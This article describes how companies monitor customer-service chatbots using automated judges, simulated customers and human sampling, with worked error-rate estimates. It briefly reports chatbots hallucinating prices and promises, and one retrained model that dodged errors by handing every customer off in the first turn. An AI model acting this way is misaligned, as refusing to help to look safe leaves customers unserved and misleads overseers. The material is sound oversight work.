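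Automated scoring took engineers working on Ask DoorDash from about one piece of employee feedback a day to 2,000 scored sessions. One day's scores showed that the assistant had started telling customers the names of its internal tools. The engineers rewrote its instructions and tested the change in simulation, and the problem became less frequent in live traffic. DoorDash uses the same judge and criteria for simulated and live sessions, so that any difference in scores comes from the conversations rather than the judge. Xu and colleagues add that a good share of the flagged failures turn out to be mistakes by the judge or gaps in the record it received.

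A judge can score live conversations for a long time without anyone noticing that it doesn't work. Luo and Gao describe a panel of judges that had been in production at Meta for over a year when the company first compared it with carefully reviewed labels from live traffic. On avoidable agent failures, which included hallucinations, wrong actions and skipped procedures, the panel's Youden's *J* was −0.022, no better than chance. Tests of the individual judges had looked acceptable, and the people working alongside the panel had been catching what it missed. After repeated audits and revisions, *J* rose to 0.55.

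### How companies combine people and judges

Most companies that use language-model judges also use human reviewers. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed practitioners in 2025 about 86 agents that were in use or being piloted. Of the 31 who answered the evaluation question, 74% relied on human evaluation, 52% used language-model judges, and 39% used both, which is three-quarters of those using judges. Because so few answered, the 74% figure has a margin of error of about 15 points, and many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks.

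"Human evaluation" in this survey includes both reading transcripts afterwards and having experts check an agent's proposal before it is carried out, such as an engineer who approves a repair to a computer system. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* cites another survey, in which 92% of teams ran judges as part of their automatic checks on new software. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the higher figure doesn't show that judges have replaced human reviewers.

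There is some evidence that combining an automated judge with human review works better than using either alone. At Meta, a judge and a person labelled each conversation separately, and a more experienced reviewer settled their disagreements. For one agent, this procedure correctly labelled task completion 82.1% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the judge and 67.9% for the first reviewer. For a second agent, the figures were 81.7%, 75.0% and 75.0%. Luo and Gao give no margins of error, and the labels recorded whether the agent finished its task, not whether its statements were true. The combined procedure also had an extra reviewer, which may account for some of the gain.

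### Who answers for a mistake

Testing before release lets a company's staff find faults before customers do, but it can't help anyone who has already been misled. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's wrong answer about fares, and a good test score wouldn't have helped the passenger who relied on it. When a reviewer finds a false promise in a real transcript, the company can write to that customer and honour the promise or correct it before he acts on it.

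This requires a way to trace the transcript back to the customer. Airbnb removes identifying details before people review conversations. A shop that does the same would need to keep a protected link to the order, so that authorized staff could contact a customer who had received a harmful answer. Simulated customers have no privacy to protect, but scenarios based on real transcripts can still contain names and addresses.

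Someone at the company also has to decide whether the chatbot is fit for release. Keeta requires a person's approval for every new version, even after it passes the automated tests and a comparison in live traffic. Girme and colleagues recommend naming one person to settle disputes about what counts as a good answer. Otherwise, the policy team may assume that an engineer has checked the policy when the engineer assumed the automated judge had done it.

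Who should fix a failure depends on its cause. Meta separates failures where the chatbot had the information it needed from those where the business never supplied it. If a shop's postage page gives no price and the chatbot invents £4.95, an engineer can teach the chatbot to admit that it doesn't know, but only the shop's staff can add the price. A person can often tell from a single transcript which kind of failure occurred. An automated test can sort thousands of failures this way if the judge knows which documents the chatbot had.

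### A combined procedure

The shop can use simulation to catch known faults before release and real conversations to discover new ones. People first read about 100 conversations, from a prototype if the chatbot is new. They turn the faults they find into scenarios for the simulated users and criteria for the judge, then check the judge's verdicts against human labels.

Before each release, the shop runs the old and new versions on the same scenarios. Besides comparing hallucination rates, it needs to check that the new version still resolves requests, because a chatbot can avoid false statements by refusing to help. In one of Keeta's experiments, a retrained model handed customers to human staff in the first turn. Inspectors found a fault in only 1.88% of its conversations, one of the lowest rates in the study, but it passed just 15.1% of the simulated cases. If the new version passes, a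 named person approves its release to a small share of customers.

The judge can then score all live conversations or, as in Airbnb's fictionalized example, a random 5% each day. People review the conversations it flags and, if necessary, correct the chatbot's answer with the customer. Similarly, the interviewed teams that used judges in Pan and colleagues' study had experts check outputs on which the judge had low confidence.

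People also have to read a random sample of the conversations that the judge passed. Suppose the chatbot holds 20,000 conversations in a week and the judge flags 1,000. Staff read 300 of the flagged conversations and find hallucinations in 90, so they estimate that about 300 of the 1,000 contain hallucinations. If they stop there, they will put the hallucination rate at 1.5%. But if they also read 300 of the 19,000 unflagged conversations and find hallucinations in three, or 1%, they will estimate another 190 cases. That raises the estimated rate to about 2.5% and means the judge caught only about 61% of the conversations with hallucinations.

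Three cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the true number of misses could be from about 40 to 550. Several weeks of reading would narrow the range. The staff should also read both samples in one mixed queue without seeing the judge's verdicts.

The random sample has to continue after the first few weeks, because the judge's errors can change with the chatbot. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, warn that measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every agent can bias the corrected results. When they corrected the judge with a random human audit, the largest bias in their estimates of agents' success rates stayed below 0.3 percentage points.

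A team with little time to read transcripts can divide its reading as Keeta does. Keeta's system sends three groups of live conversations for detailed inspection: those that look most suspicious, which yield the most faults; those near the judge's threshold, which show where the judge is unsure; and some with low scores or from rare situations, which can reveal unfamiliar faults. Keeta uses a separate language model for most of this inspection, but the same division would suit human readers. *CARE* treats the resulting failure rate as a lower bound, because most conversations are never inspected in detail.

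Each confirmed fault then becomes a new scenario. If a reader discovers that the chatbot promises free gift wrapping every December, a simulated customer will ask the next version about gift wrapping, even in July. Before adding the scenario, staff should check whether the chatbot, an outdated document, a broken tool or the judge caused the fault.

### When mistakes do more harm

The shop can accept some wrong answers about gift wrapping, so reading a few hundred transcripts a month may be enough. As the possible harm grows, it needs more test scenarios for dangerous cases and more human reading. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* found that automated judges differed most from people on measures of safety, so they may be least reliable in the cases where the shop most needs them to be right. The paper recommends that people validate those scores.

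Stricter standards also need much larger tests. Warne and colleagues mention a required pass rate of 99.9% for some situations. To show at the 95% confidence level that fewer than 1 conversation in 1,000 fails, a team needs about 3,000 independent conversations without a failure. DoorDash's simulator could run that many in about 50 minutes, while reading them at three minutes each would take 150 hours. Even if the simulated customers behaved exactly like real ones and the judge made no mistakes, a chatbot that passed this test could still fail almost 100 of the next 100,000 customers.

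Reading every conversation is rarely worth the cost. Reading 100,000 conversations at three minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or £100,000 at £20 an hour. If ten of them contain a fault and the reader catches every one in time, reading pays for itself only if each fault would have cost more than £10,000. A false promise of a £30 refund would cost far less than that, but advice that leads to a house fire could cost far more.

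Someone who reads the transcript the next day is too late to stop such advice. A person could approve each reply before the chatbot sends it, but this safeguard is weak when the person is busy, as it was with the physicians who let faulty drafts through. Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed instead restricted what their agents could do, for example by giving them fixed sequences of steps or preventing them from changing live systems. The shop could let its chatbot explain how to return a kettle but have it pass any question about a damaged power cord to a person.
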